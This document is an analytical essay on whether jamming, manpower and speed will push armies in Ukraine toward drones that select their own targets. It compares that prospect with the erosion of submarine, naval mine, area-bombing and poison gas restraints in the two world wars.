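McAuliffe fears that battlefield incentives will displace human targeting, but she treats these incentives as a single force. There are several, and some are reasons to automate the drone's flight but not the choice of target.

Jamming is the plainest case for giving up the choice, since nobody can approve a target that nobody has seen.

A shortage of pilots is a shortage of flying skill, which software can supply while a person still approves each attack. Suppose software flies the drones and finds possible targets, each flight lasts 15 minutes, and a person needs 20 seconds to look at the picture and approve an attack. Ten drones would together need 200 seconds of attention every 15 minutes, less than a quarter of one person's time. One operator couldn't safely supervise the 45 drones that simple division allows, because requests will sometimes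 arrive together and tired people approve too easily. Replacing ten pilots with one supervisor frees nine people, and removing the supervisor would free only one more. An army that wants many drones per operator therefore gets most of what it wants without letting machines select targets, as long as the links to the drones work.

Much the same is true of attacks on pilots. Kramer notes that drone crews have become prime targets, but an army can protect them by moving them away from the front. Fedorov forecasts that remote piloting will take soldiers out of danger first, and that autonomous attack will come later. The person who approves an attack could sit in Kyiv if a satellite or a chain of relays carried the drone's video.

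Both arguments depend on a link to the drone, so jamming matters even to commanders mainly worried about manpower. With a good connection, one supervisor in a safe place can replace many pilots. If jamming cuts that connection, the army has to choose between a pilot close to the front using a cable and a drone that decides on its own.

Officials most readily cite speed as the pressure to let drones choose their own targets. Danylo Tsvok, who heads Ukraine's Defence AI Center, said in June 2026 that humans slow decisions down. Small Wars Journal warns that if one side fields swarms that attack without approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences. How much a few seconds matter depends on the target. A truck at 40 km/h travels about 55 metres while a person takes five seconds to decide, a short delay given that the drone has probably spent several minutes getting there. A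 jet-powered drone at 500 km/h travels almost 700 metres in those five seconds, which may be enough to lose the interception. The argument from speed is therefore strongest in air defence, where the target is usually an uncrewed aircraft. It is much weaker for attacks on soldiers and vehicles, unless the enemy has become so quick that every stage of an attack must take less time.

Finally, some weapons never had a pilot to replace. A long-range drone that flies to stored coordinates hits whatever is there when it arrives. If it can recognise a fuel tank and correct its aim, it may become more accurate, and some experts quoted by Kramer argue that armies should eventually be required to put AI in weapons for this reason. A weapon that identifies its target before striking could be better for civilians, but that depends on what it has been trained to find, which in Zaporizhzhia was propane.

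National ambition also encourages autonomy. As minister, Fedorov said in a profile reprinted as Caspian Post's *Enter the Killer Robots* that autonomous weapons are "the new nuclear weapons" and predicted that countries that have them will be protected. The comparison is doubtful, since nuclear weapons deter by threatening destruction on a scale that a drone cannot match. But a government that believes it won't readily promise to do without autonomous weapons, whether or not jamming cuts its radio links.

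### Military reasons to keep a person choosing

A practical objection to the weapon is that a drone with no link sends its commander no information. In Kokhanovskyy's story, the army had to fly piloted drones over the area to find out what the autonomous ones had done. A piloted drone usually provides information even when it misses, because its crew watches the ground for the whole flight. Small Wars Journal makes the related point that without operator logs or video, an army struggles to learn why an attack went wrong, although its commanders remain legally responsible for the result.

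False detections are the easiest objection to quantify. Suppose a drone searches a stretch of road where, for every real target, its camera sees 50 other objects, such as civilian cars, burnt-out wrecks and friendly vehicles. Its software recognises 90% of real targets and mistakes 2% of the other objects for targets. For each real target on the road, it will make on average 0.9 correct detections and 1 false one (50 × 0.02). More than half of its detections are therefore wrong, even though it correctly rejects 98% of the other objects.

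This is tolerable while a person checks each picture, because they can reject most of the mistakes. We can see what happens when nobody checks by returning to the army that launches 100 drones a day and loses contact with 30 of them before the pilot has picked a target. We assume that the pilots make no mistakes, that every drone left to itself attacks something, and that every attack hits.

| Other objects mistaken for targets | Real targets hit, person always chooses | Real targets hit, machine always chooses | Real targets hit, machine chooses only after the link fails | Wrong objects hit in this mixed case |
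|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70 | 47 | 84 | 16 |
| 1% | 70 | 64 | 89 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 70 | 95 | 98 | 2 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. With mediocre software, an army does worse if machines choose every target than if people do. It does best if people choose while the link works and the machine takes over when it fails. The 30 drones that lost their link would have been lost anyway, so the army needn't worry about wasting them. Its remaining reason to hold back is what the 16 wrong attacks might hit.

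This makes the mixed arrangement the most tempting one, and it becomes practical long before software is good enough to replace pilots entirely. If a rule required a person to choose every target, the first challenge to it would be a request to exempt drones that have lost their link.

The software has to be more accurate when real targets are rare. If there are 500 other objects for each real target, the share of detections that are wrong rises to 92% at the 2% error rate, and is still 36% at 0.1%. Much of the front in Ukraine is like this, because soldiers hide, vehicles stay under nets, and wrecks from earlier attacks lie in the open. Developers can reduce false detections by requiring more certainty before the drone attacks, but the drone will then fly past more of the real targets.

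Friendly fire is harder to prevent with better recognition software. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks and trucks, and each has captured vehicles from the other, so correctly identifying a tank as a T-72 doesn't establish which side is using it. The drone also needs either the current positions of its own side's troops, which change by the hour, or a signal from them, which the enemy can jam or use to locate the troops. A crew in touch with neighbouring units can ask whether the vehicle is theirs. An army can reduce the risk by sending autonomous drones only well beyond its own positions, as Ukraine presumably did in Crimea, but most FPV kills happen close to the front line, where the two sides' troops are mixed.

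The contest between decoys and targeting software has no natural end. Better software will reject today's inflatable tank, and the enemy will then make one that gives off heat like an engine. People fall for decoys too, but a crew that has hit two dummies will look more carefully at the third. A hundred drones with the same software will all make the same mistake until somebody updates it, so the enemy needs to find only one pattern that works.

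Commanders also choose targets for reasons that aren't visible in the drone's video. A brigade may want to spare the first truck and follow it to the depot, save its drones for an assault at dawn, or leave a bridge standing because its own troops need it the next day. Soldiers in this war have also surrendered to drones, and somebody has to notice when they do. Even perfect recognition of trucks doesn't help with these decisions. Before launch, a commander can put some of these wishes into the drone's instructions by setting an area, a time and a type of target, but can't revise them once the link is lost.

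So wasted drones and mistaken identity matter less as accuracy improves, but concerns about friendly fire, decoys and control fade more slowly or not at all. Those concerns give armies good reason to keep having a person choose the target in most attacks for years, even if no treaty requires it. They are strongest in the crowded strip near the front line and weaker deep in enemy territory, where there are no friendly troops and the commander couldn't have watched the attack anyway. That may be why Ukraine's best-documented tests were in Crimea and Russia's were over a city some distance behind the front.

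Enthusiasm for autonomy also varies within the Ukrainian army. Fedorov told Kramer that robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible to preserve soldiers' lives, and half a dozen rank-and-file soldiers backed his push for technology that puts fewer people at the front. Senior generals have called his ideas fanciful or naive. Fedorov and the generals disagreed about the whole direction of the war, from infantry assaults to artillery shells, so their dispute is weak evidence of their views on letting machines select targets. It does suggest that a minister's wish for autonomous weapons won't quickly become practice.

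### Ukrainian and Russian rules

Reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous attacks and reports that it has no policy on autonomous weapons can both be true. Ukraine appears to have a single instruction banning such attacks, but no policy like the American directive, which would also define the weapons, name the officials who can approve exceptions, and require tests.

The content of the instruction is less certain, because accounts of it differ. UNITED24 Media says it requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, while Small Wars Journal says it bans the use of AI at that point. Taken literally, such a ban would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukraine buys, so the rule can't work that way in practice. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans. Under that wording, a drone might lawfully choose a truck or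 another drone as its target, but not a soldier.

The rule seems to have some force. According to Tom's Hardware, officials at the press event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing with defence companies how to relax it. They would have little reason to do so if everyone already ignored the rule. But the tests in Crimea struck real targets. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on fully autonomous operation, unless the ministry exempts trials or somebody approved each target before launch and Fedorov didn't mention it. The 2024 test is less clearly a breach, because the rule may not have existed then.

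Ukraine's official position leaves room for such drones. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of that position, Ukraine does not field systems that can select and attack targets without human involvement, and it has supported UN resolutions that emphasise the human role in the use of force. A drone that has flown in a handful of combat tests and isn't in mass production can still count as not fielded. That would change only gradually, as tests turned into deliveries.

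Mako also worries that practice lower down the chain of command will get ahead of the rules. Armies write rules for a piece of equipment, buy it and maintain it, but a software update a week later can change what it does. Commanders under pressure may come to see removing human control as necessary and do it without waiting for permission. Mako is writing about American forces, but Ukraine looks more exposed to this problem because hundreds of companies supply its army and a programme promoted by Fedorov lets soldiers choose their own weapons from an online shop. If the ministry banned autonomous attacks, it would have to inform every brigade that can order drones and every engineer who can update them.

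Russia does not appear to have published a comparable rule for its drone units. In UN talks it has opposed new binding law and argued that each state should decide for itself how to keep weapons under human control. In 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. If Russia's army has an internal rule on human approval, the Molniya strikes show that the rule either allows trials over a city or treats selecting a petrol station as a person's choice. In the second case, Russia could keep flying the same drones even after signing a treaty that required a person to choose every target.

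## Submarines, naval mines and city bombing: wartime rules that gave way

Lin's prediction about limits on AI weapons is based on a rule that navies abandoned in both world wars. A submarine could obey it only by surfacing in front of a ship that might open fire or radio for help. British bomber crews later faced a comparable choice, because hitting a factory meant flying by day, when German fighters could see them. In both cases enemy defences made restraint more dangerous, much as jamming makes it harder to follow a rule that a person must choose every target. Naval mines are different because they already went off without anyone deciding to fire, and states tried to limit them anyway.

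### Submarines before 1917

An old custom of naval war, often called the cruiser rules, required a warship to stop and search an enemy merchant ship, and allowed it to sink the ship only once the people on board were safe. The first German submarine to sink a British merchant ship, U-17, largely followed these rules. In October 1914 its captain let the crew of the *Glitra* get into their lifeboats, sank the ship and towed the boats towards the shore. A submarine towing lifeboats can't dive, so U-17 would have been an easy target for any British warship that turned up.

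Germany abandoned the custom first. In February 1915 it declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone where its submarines would sink Allied merchant ships without warning, and called this retaliation for the British blockade. In May a submarine torpedoed the liner *Lusitania* and killed 1,198 people, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025). More than a hundred were American. The United States was still neutral, and its anger made Germany pull back twice, after the sinking of the *Arabic* in August 1915 and after the attack on the *Sussex* in spring 1916.

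Meanwhile the British made it dangerous for submarines to surface. They put guns on merchant ships and sent out "Q-ships", warships disguised as freighters, which opened fire once a submarine came close. Some merchant captains tried ramming. Germany shot one of them, Charles Fryatt, in July 1916 for an attempt the year before. The execution is hard to reconcile with an order the German Admiralty had issued in June 1914. According to *Legal Rights in the War at Sea* (1939), a statement of the British position, the order required German officers to treat the crew of an armed merchant ship that merely resisted capture as honourable prisoners of war.

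Even so, German submarines made most of their attacks on the surface until 1917, roughly as the custom required. This suited their captains, because a submarine carried only a few torpedoes and shells for the deck gun were cheap. Lothar von Arnauld de la Perière sank more than 190 ships, most of them this way and many of them in the Mediterranean, where the defences were weaker. How much the custom disadvantaged a submarine depended on where it was fighting, just as the disadvantage of keeping a pilot in control of a drone varies along the front in Ukraine.

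In December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the German naval staff, calculated that if submarines could sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month, Britain would have to make peace within five months. Germany's leaders expected unrestricted attacks to bring the United States into the war but bet that American troops would arrive too late. The attacks began on 1 February 1917, and the United States declared war on 6 April. That month the submarines sank more than 850,000 tons, above Holtzendorff's target, but Britain fought on and convoys brought the losses down. Germany's official naval history later criticised the admirals for making too little use of submarines under the old rules.

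Bell lists military necessity among Germany's justifications. The German command used the term in its everyday sense. Its forecast was wrong, because abandoning the rule helped Germany lose the war, but the people in charge believed it, and that was enough to end the rule.

### A clear rule that submarines could hardly obey

After the war the naval powers tried to write the custom into a treaty. The text they agreed in Washington in 1922 would have let states punish offending captains as pirates, but France didn't ratify it and it never took effect. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 kept the rule but left out the criminal penalty, as Admiral Karl Dönitz's defence pointed out at Nuremberg, according to a transcript from Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project.

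Article 22 of the 1930 treaty held submarines to the same law as surface ships. A warship could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers "in a place of safety", unless the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the people in them would be safe in the sea and weather at the time, with land close by or another ship able to pick them up. These conditions were rarely met in the middle of the Atlantic.

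Most of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit. *Submarine and Place of Safety*, a law journal comment from 1941, records that the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan confirmed it in a protocol on 6 November 1936. Other states could join, and 48 had accepted the rule by the outbreak of war, including Germany. The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*, the official list of members, includes Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia, none of which had a coast. Many members gave up nothing by accepting the rule, so the number of members was a poor guide to how well it would hold in a war.

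Some people doubted at the time that the rule would hold. In 1935 the First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, told the British Parliament that Germany would accept the rule whether or not other powers kept it (Hansard, 1935). Aneurin Bevan, a Labour member, asked whether a nation on the verge of defeat would keep the rule if breaking it could bring victory. Eyres Monsell called this "a policy of despair", since on that reasoning nobody could make a treaty with anyone. That is a good reason to want the rule to hold, but not a reason to expect that a losing nation would keep it.

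Sailors raised the practical objection. A 1932 article from the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out that a submarine had no place of safety for the people aboard a merchant ship, so it couldn't legally sink the ship even after a proper summons and search. Following the procedure would be futile and would expose the submarine to ramming or gunfire. The article advised merchant captains to assume that a submarine surfacing nearby meant to attack. This was sensible advice, but it gave submarine captains another reason to stay under water.

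The rule also left open how much a merchant ship could do before it lost protection. The treaty did not forbid guns or radios on merchant ships. Britain held, in the 1939 statement, that a merchant ship could carry arms to defend itself but not to attack. A submarine captain looking through a periscope could not tell which purpose a gun was meant for. Bell concludes from the failure of the interwar treaties that vague principles can't regulate a new weapon. This fits the question of armed ships better than the duty to the crew, which was precise. Submarine captains broke that part of the rule too, because they could seldom follow it safely.

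### Germany's steps from September 1939

Germany began the war under naval regulations that followed the London rule. On the first day, the captain of U-30 mistook the liner *Athenia* for an armed warship and sank it, breaking his orders to spare passenger liners. Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, later admitted that the navy had altered U-30's log for political purposes. The Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, a 1946 report by three American officers who attended the trial, traces how Germany then loosened the orders.

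| Date | German measure |
|---|---|
| 24 September 1939 | Captains may attack at once any ship that uses its radio when ordered to stop. The navy soon adds ships that radio on sighting a submarine. |
| 29 October | Captains may attack passenger ships under escort. |
| 17 November | Captains may attack armed passenger liners. |
| 24 November | Germany warns neutral ships that they enter a "danger zone" at their peril. |
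| Late November or early December | War Order No. 154 forbids rescuing survivors. (The American officers date it to early 1940.) |
| Winter 1939–40 | Captains may torpedo neutral ships without warning in certain coastal waters, if the sinking can pass for a mine. |
| February 1940 | Neutral ships bound for an enemy port lose their protection. |

British merchant ships had standing orders to report every submarine they sighted. On 24 September Britain announced that it would soon arm all of them. Three days later the Admiralty planned to fit those that could make 17 knots with depth charges, which are of little use except for attacking a submerged submarine. Dönitz told the court that merchant ships carried guns in order to use them.

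The radio was probably as dangerous as the gun. Suppose a crew needs half an hour to lower its boats and row clear. A patrol aircraft flying at 150 mph covers 75 miles in that time, so one message could bring it overhead while the submarine was still on the surface obeying the law. Small risks of this kind add up. If each lawful sinking carried a 5% chance of losing the submarine, the crew would have only about an even chance of surviving 14 of them. (The 5% is invented, but a submarine needed many sinkings to matter.)

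Both prosecution and defence at Nuremberg accepted that a merchant ship under naval escort lost its right to a summons and search. As Britain gathered more ships into convoys, the rule covered fewer of them, and a submarine that surfaced to summon the rest risked attack by guns and aircraft.

Dönitz presented each German step as retaliation for a British one, but the dates don't support this well. The first German order against ships that used their radios came on the same day as the British announcement about guns. The American officers also thought Germany was "both prepared and anxious" to escape the treaty, which they said had made effective submarine warfare against commerce impossible. The danger zone is the clearest deliberate breach, because a neutral ship that stopped when ordered had done nothing to lose its protection.

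War Order No. 154 dropped what was left of the duty to the crew. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *Direct Examination of Doenitz* gives the order's wording from his testimony: "Concern yourself only with the safety of your own boat." Captains didn't always obey. In September 1942 U-156 torpedoed the *Laconia*, which was carrying British soldiers and civilians and well over a thousand Italian prisoners of war. When the captain heard Italians calling for help, he took about 190 people aboard and broadcast a promise not to attack any ship that came to help. Dönitz sent more submarines to join the rescue. Four days after the sinking, an American bomber attacked and nearly sank U-156 while it was towing four or five lifeboats and displaying a Red Cross flag on its bridge.

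Dönitz then forbade all his captains to attempt any rescue, including righting capsized lifeboats or handing over food and water. The bombing showed how dangerous it had become to follow the treaty, but it doesn't explain why he sent the order to every submarine instead of only the three then at the scene. He gave the court no clear answer on this.

### The American order of 7 December 1941

The United States went into the London conference of 1930 wanting to abolish submarines. It argued that they had "revolted the conscience of the world", as quoted in the Lieber Institute's article. On 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan.

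The speed suggests that the navy had decided beforehand, and Joel Holwitt's history of the order confirms it. *Execute Against Japan* (Wisecup, 2010), an American admiral's review of the book, describes how the navy prepared. A March 1941 memorandum recommended the policy, but the navy's General Board rejected it. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, kept the memorandum. He knew that the State Department would never agree, so he didn't ask. He wrote to Admiral Thomas Hart, the fleet commander in the Philippines, and a submarine officer delivered the same message to Hart in person. Holwitt apparently found no document showing that the country's civilian leaders took part in the decision.

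Morgan's *Execute Against Japan* (2016), another review of the same book, concludes that the policy did not result from Pearl Harbor. American planners had expected for decades to fight Japan across the Pacific, and submarines were the only ships that could reach its trade routes at the start. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet for most of the war, later defended the policy on the grounds that Japanese merchant ships were usually armed and always tried to attack American submarines. But the order came before the United States had any wartime experience of this. Reciprocity couldn't have saved the rule in the Pacific, because the United States didn't wait for Japan to break it.

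Bell thinks the American campaign seemed more legitimate than Germany's in the First World War because it kept closer to military objectives. This is hard to accept given Morgan's account, in which American submarines were sinking wooden fishing boats by the end and some crews had machine-gunned survivors. The campaign's success may explain its reputation better, since, with the help of mines, it reduced Japan's merchant fleet to less than a quarter of its original tonnage.

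The rule had still affected how the American navy trained in peacetime. Many American submariners believed that if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning, an enemy could hunt them down as pirates. Wisecup reports that they trained to fight fast warships and developed few of the tactics they later used against freighters. An army that honestly keeps a limit on autonomy might likewise start a war less ready than one that only pretended to keep it. But the American navy learned in time to win, so keeping a limit in peacetime doesn't necessarily mean losing the war in which it is abandoned.

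### Nuremberg and what was left of the rule

At Nuremberg, Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, asked to put questions to Nimitz about how American submarines had fought. Nimitz replied that they attacked merchant ships without warning in announced zones, except for hospital ships and ships that had been promised safe passage. He said they generally didn't rescue survivors if doing so would put the submarine at undue additional risk or keep it from its mission. In 1946 the tribunal convicted Dönitz of waging aggressive war and of war crimes, and sentenced him to ten years in prison. The conviction covered breaches of the 1936 protocol, but the judges didn't base the sentence on those breaches, partly because of Nimitz's answers.

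The US Navy lawyer Harbin concludes in *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* that breaking the protocol had become an unpunishable offence and that Nimitz's answers proved the law impractical. The first claim fits Dönitz's sentence fairly well, but the second goes too far, because although two navies dropped the rule when surfacing was dangerous, submarines had mostly kept a similar one in 1916 where the defences allowed it.

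The rule against killing survivors held up better. In January 1942 Hitler told the Japanese ambassador that he would have to order submarines to shoot at lifeboats. No such order emerged at the trial, and the navy's commander, Erich Raeder, stated that he and Dönitz had flatly rejected the idea. More than a hundred submarine officers signed a statement that they hadn't read the order of September 1942 as permission to kill, though they were helping their old commander, so their statement is weak evidence on its own. But the courts did distinguish killing survivors from leaving them. The British shot Captain Heinz Eck, who had sunk a ship and then fired on the wreckage while survivors were clinging to it. In *United Kingdom v Moehle* (1946), the trial of Karl-Heinz Moehle, who had briefed submarine captains, the argument was that an order not to rescue because rescue was dangerous would be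 legal, but an order to kill survivors would clearly be illegal. The court sentenced Moehle to five years for what he had told the captains.

The duty not to fire on survivors mostly lasted, unlike the duty to rescue them. A submarine that rescued a crew risked its own destruction, while one that held its fire usually risked very little. Eck did claim a military reason for firing, that aircraft might spot the wreckage and find him.

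The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Proces-Verbale relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* still lists the protocol as in force, and states have made no new treaty on submarine warfare since. The US Navy's handbook, which Harbin quotes, repeats the duty to collect the shipwrecked but lets a submarine report their position instead if a rescue would put it in undue danger or stop its mission. It also lists cases in which a submarine may attack without meeting the old conditions, such as when the enemy has made its merchant shipping part of its war effort and obeying the protocol would endanger the submarine or keep it from doing its task. In a long war between major powers, that exception could cover nearly everything at sea. Harbin also cites the lawyer Howard Levie, who predicted that states would again find reasons to ignore the protocol in a third world war, but that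 pressure from neutral countries might make them obey it in a smaller one.

### Naval mines

A contact mine explodes when something touches it, whether a battleship or a fishing boat. Mines that broke loose in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept killing people after the war ended, and China told the 1907 Hague conference that they had killed more than 500 of its citizens. In response, the conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, an early attempt to limit a weapon that fires without a person deciding to fire it.

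The convention allowed naval mines but restricted their use. It forbade anchored contact mines that stayed dangerous after breaking free of their moorings, and drifting ones that stayed dangerous for more than an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. States could not mine an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object" of stopping commercial shipping, so any navy could comply by claiming a second purpose. States had to take every possible precaution to protect peaceful ships, and if they stopped watching a minefield, they had to announce the danger zone "as soon as military exigencies permit". After the war they had to clear their mines.

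These conditions were weak from the start. France and Germany refused to accept the article on commercial shipping. The convention applied only if every country in the war had joined it, and Russia didn't sign, so it never formally bound anyone in the First World War.

Germany was the first to ignore the rules on naval mines. On the night of 4 August 1914, a converted passenger steamer, the *Königin Luise*, set out to mine the sea off the coast of Suffolk. British warships sank it the next day. On 6 August one of its mines sank the British cruiser *Amphion* and killed about 150 people, including German sailors whom the British had just rescued. Later mines sank neutral ships and trawlers. Britain protested, then mined the approaches to the Strait of Dover in October and announced the limits of the danger area. In November it declared the whole North Sea a military zone. Britain's early mines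 were badly made, and many tore loose from their moorings. Several thousand mines, most of them British, washed up in the neutral Netherlands during the war.

Minesweepers made the duty to warn of minefields harder to comply with, because announcing exactly where the mines were would show the enemy where to sweep and which water was safe. The convention had allowed for this by letting navies delay the warning, so a navy could hide a minefield from everybody and still claim to obey. In 1918 the United States and Britain laid about 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway to trap submarines, and spent much of the following year sweeping them up.

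In late 1939 Germany began dropping magnetic mines, which explode when a steel hull passes nearby. Since a ship doesn't have to touch them, a lawyer could argue that a treaty about contact mines didn't cover them.

The duty to warn nevertheless survived both wars. In 1984 the United States secretly had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. Two years later the International Court of Justice, drawing on the principles behind the 1907 convention, ruled that the United States had broken customary law by not disclosing the mines' existence and location. A navy gives up less by announcing a danger area than by forgoing mines, especially when it wants ships to stay away.

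### From daylight raids to area bombing

In 1939 no treaty dealt specifically with bombing from aircraft. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbade attacks on undefended towns, and draft rules for air warfare from 1923 had never become law. Any restraint came from a public exchange of promises. On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the governments concerned to declare that they would not bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities, provided all their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed.

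Germany broke the promise in Poland almost at once, and its bombers set much of Warsaw on fire on 25 September. The promise held for some months between Germany and the western Allies. British crews had orders to attack warships at sea but not in dock, where a stray bomb could kill civilians.

Bombers could follow those orders only in daylight, when German defences made flying very dangerous. On 18 December 1939, 22 British Wellington bombers reached the German coast near Wilhelmshaven to look for warships. Radar detected them, and fighters and anti-aircraft guns destroyed 12. No air force can sustain such losses. British aircraft that dropped leaflets over Germany at night suffered few losses, and by the spring of 1940 most of Bomber Command had moved to night operations.

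On 15 May 1940, the day after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, the British government authorised raids on oil and rail targets in the Ruhr, but its instructions still forbade indiscriminate bombing. German bombs fell on London in August, and the British bombed Berlin the following night. The Blitz began in September. On 16 December, after the German raid on Coventry, the British deliberately targeted a city centre for the first time, at Mannheim.

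Most crews were still trying to hit factories and railway yards. In August 1941 David Butt, a civil servant, gave the government his analysis of more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken as they released their bombs that June and July. Among crews who reported attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, with its smoke and heavy defences, the figure was one in ten.

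The true record was worse, because about a third of the aircraft that set out never claimed to have attacked. If that average held for the Ruhr, about seven of every hundred bombers sent there got within five miles of their target. A circle of that radius covers almost 79 square miles, so most of those seven would have missed any particular factory by a long way.

Bombing was Britain's only means of striking Germany directly, but aiming aids good enough to find a factory at night weren't ready, so Britain chose a target that was too big to miss. A directive of 14 February 1942 told Bomber Command to concentrate on "the morale of the enemy civil population", and on industrial workers in particular. The next day the head of the air force, Charles Portal, wrote that the aiming points were to be "the built-up areas, not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories".

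The new policy relied on Gee, a radio system that let crews fix their position at night accurately enough to find a city. British planners expected the Germans to jam it within about six months, and jamming began that August. Better aids followed, including Oboe, which from December 1942 could guide marker aircraft to within a few hundred yards of a point in the Ruhr. The technical excuse for aiming at whole cities was getting weaker, but the raids grew. Bomber Command burned much of Hamburg in July 1943 and Dresden in February 1945. By then Britain had built a force, a doctrine and expectations around attacking cities. Neither side, however, dropped the poison gas that both had stockpiled.

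The American air force met the same defences and at first chose differently. On 14 October 1943 it lost 60 of the 291 bombers it sent to Schweinfurt by day. It suspended deep raids until it had fighters with enough range to escort the bombers, then resumed them in daylight, which shows that German fighters hadn't forced everyone to give up daylight bombing. But American crews often bombed by radar through cloud and hit whatever was underneath. Over Japan, where high winds and cloud spoiled precision attacks, the Americans turned to fire raids, and the one on Tokyo in March 1945 killed perhaps 100,000 people.

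The first protocol to the Geneva Conventions restored the rule on paper in 1977. It forbids treating clearly separate military targets in a city as a single target for bombardment, which is roughly what the 1942 directive allowed.

### How far the comparison with jamming goes

Submarine warfare is the closest parallel to the effect of jamming on drones. The London rule required a submarine to surface and get the crew to safety before sinking a ship. A rule that a person must choose every target similarly requires a drone pilot to look at an image and select a target before attacking. In both cases, the enemy's defences exploit that extra step, so an attacker who skips it avoids most of them.

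Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, argues that the success or failure of such rules depends largely on qualities of the weapon, including its effectiveness, novelty and notoriety. The target's defences also matter, since a submarine that could obey the law when attacking an unarmed freighter far from help could hardly do so against an armed one with a radio.

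A captain who obeyed the London rule, though, could lose his submarine and some 50 men, while an army that obeys a rule on target selection loses an attack and a drone worth a few hundred dollars. Nobody dies directly because the army obeyed, but it fails to hit some targets, and Russian or Ukrainian guns go on firing. A government may find that easier to tolerate than sunk submarines, but front-line soldiers may not. If the army relies on fibre-optic cable and moves its drone pilots closer to the front, its crews again face some of the risk.

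Bombing shows, more worryingly, how a small step can undermine a rule without breaking it. Flying at night was consistent with the promise to bomb only military targets, but crews could no longer find a factory, so the promise became almost impossible to keep. Terminal guidance is less dangerous because the pilot still has to mark the target first. The danger would grow if jamming forced pilots to mark targets from farther and farther away, until they were marking a few pixels they couldn't identify. Their choice of target would then be nominal, as it was for bomber crews over the Ruhr.

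The American escort fighters resemble fibre-optic drones because both let a force keep its method despite the enemy's defences. Such remedies have to arrive before the alternative becomes a habit. By the time Oboe improved its aim, Bomber Command had been attacking cities as a matter of policy for ten months, and it did not return to its earlier restraint.

Two differences make this history an unreliable guide, and they have opposite implications. The first is that most of these breaches were visible, which repeatedly gave the other side a grievance to act on. It also gave neutral countries something to punish, which is why Germany restrained its submarines twice before 1917. When German leaders could hide a breach, they tried. In the winter of 1939–40, submarine captains in the Bristol Channel had orders to fire only when nobody would see the torpedo's wake, and to fake their logs so that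 Germany could tell neutral governments that their ships had hit mines. In February 1945, when Hitler was thinking of renouncing the Geneva Convention, Dönitz advised that it would be better to take the necessary measures without warning and save face. A drone that picks its own target offers similar concealment without a faked log.

The other difference is whom the rules protected. The submarine rule protected sailors and passengers, and Roosevelt's appeal was meant to protect people in their homes from bombing, so breaking either one killed civilians. A rule on autonomy governs how an army makes a decision. An army could break it repeatedly by letting drones attack tanks, without harming anyone a pilot would have spared. That gives an enemy less to avenge, but it also gives soldiers less reason to keep the rule when it gets in their way. The restraint against shooting people in the water,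 which needed no explanation, lasted best among German submariners.

Of the three, the mine convention is the closest to rules on autonomous weapons, since it allowed weapons that fired without a human decision and regulated the device and its location instead. Dutch villagers who found a mine on the beach could at least establish whose it was and whether it was still live, while someone who finds a captured drone with encrypted software can learn much less from it.

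## Poison gas, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines: restraints kept and restraints dropped

Britain and Germany both had plenty of poison gas in the Second World War, but neither used it when bombing cities such as Coventry and Hamburg. This is the best evidence that armies can keep a limit through a major war without inspections, but it has to be weighed against the use of gas by other armies in the same decade. Few armies have had much reason to break the ban on blinding lasers. Six countries have recently decided that the ban on anti-personnel mines puts their security at too much risk.

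### From The Hague to Ypres

In 1899, states meeting at The Hague promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Hardly any such weapons existed then. The promise applied only in a war between states that had made it, and it lapsed if a state that had not made it joined in.

On 22 April 1915, German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres opened almost 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over French and Algerian trenches. The line broke along several kilometres, but the German command had treated the attack as an experiment and had few reserves ready to exploit the gap.

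Germany argued that a cylinder isn't a projectile and that France had already fired grenades filled with tear gas. The first argument is correct as a reading of the declaration, but the Hague Regulations also banned "poison or poisoned weapons", and it is hard to argue that this didn't cover chlorine.

Some German commanders foresaw retaliation. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria warned that the enemy would copy the weapon and could use it far more often, since the wind in Flanders usually blows from the west. But Germany had the strongest chemical industry in the world, and its leaders hoped to gain from the weapon before anyone could answer, which weakened the threat of retaliation. British troops released their own chlorine at Loos that September, five months after Germany's first chlorine attack. By 1918 gas had injured more than a million people and killed around 90,000.

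### Why gas stayed out of battle in Europe, 1939–45

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war by any delivery method, including release from cylinders, which an earlier ban had not covered. It did not prohibit states from making or storing gas, and it had no provision for inspections. Britain, France and others reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so the protocol amounted to a ban on first use.

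The main European powers all held stocks during the Second World War. Apart from a few isolated or disputed incidents, none of them used gas in battle. (The German government was meanwhile murdering people in gas chambers by the million, so general humanity had nothing to do with its restraint.)

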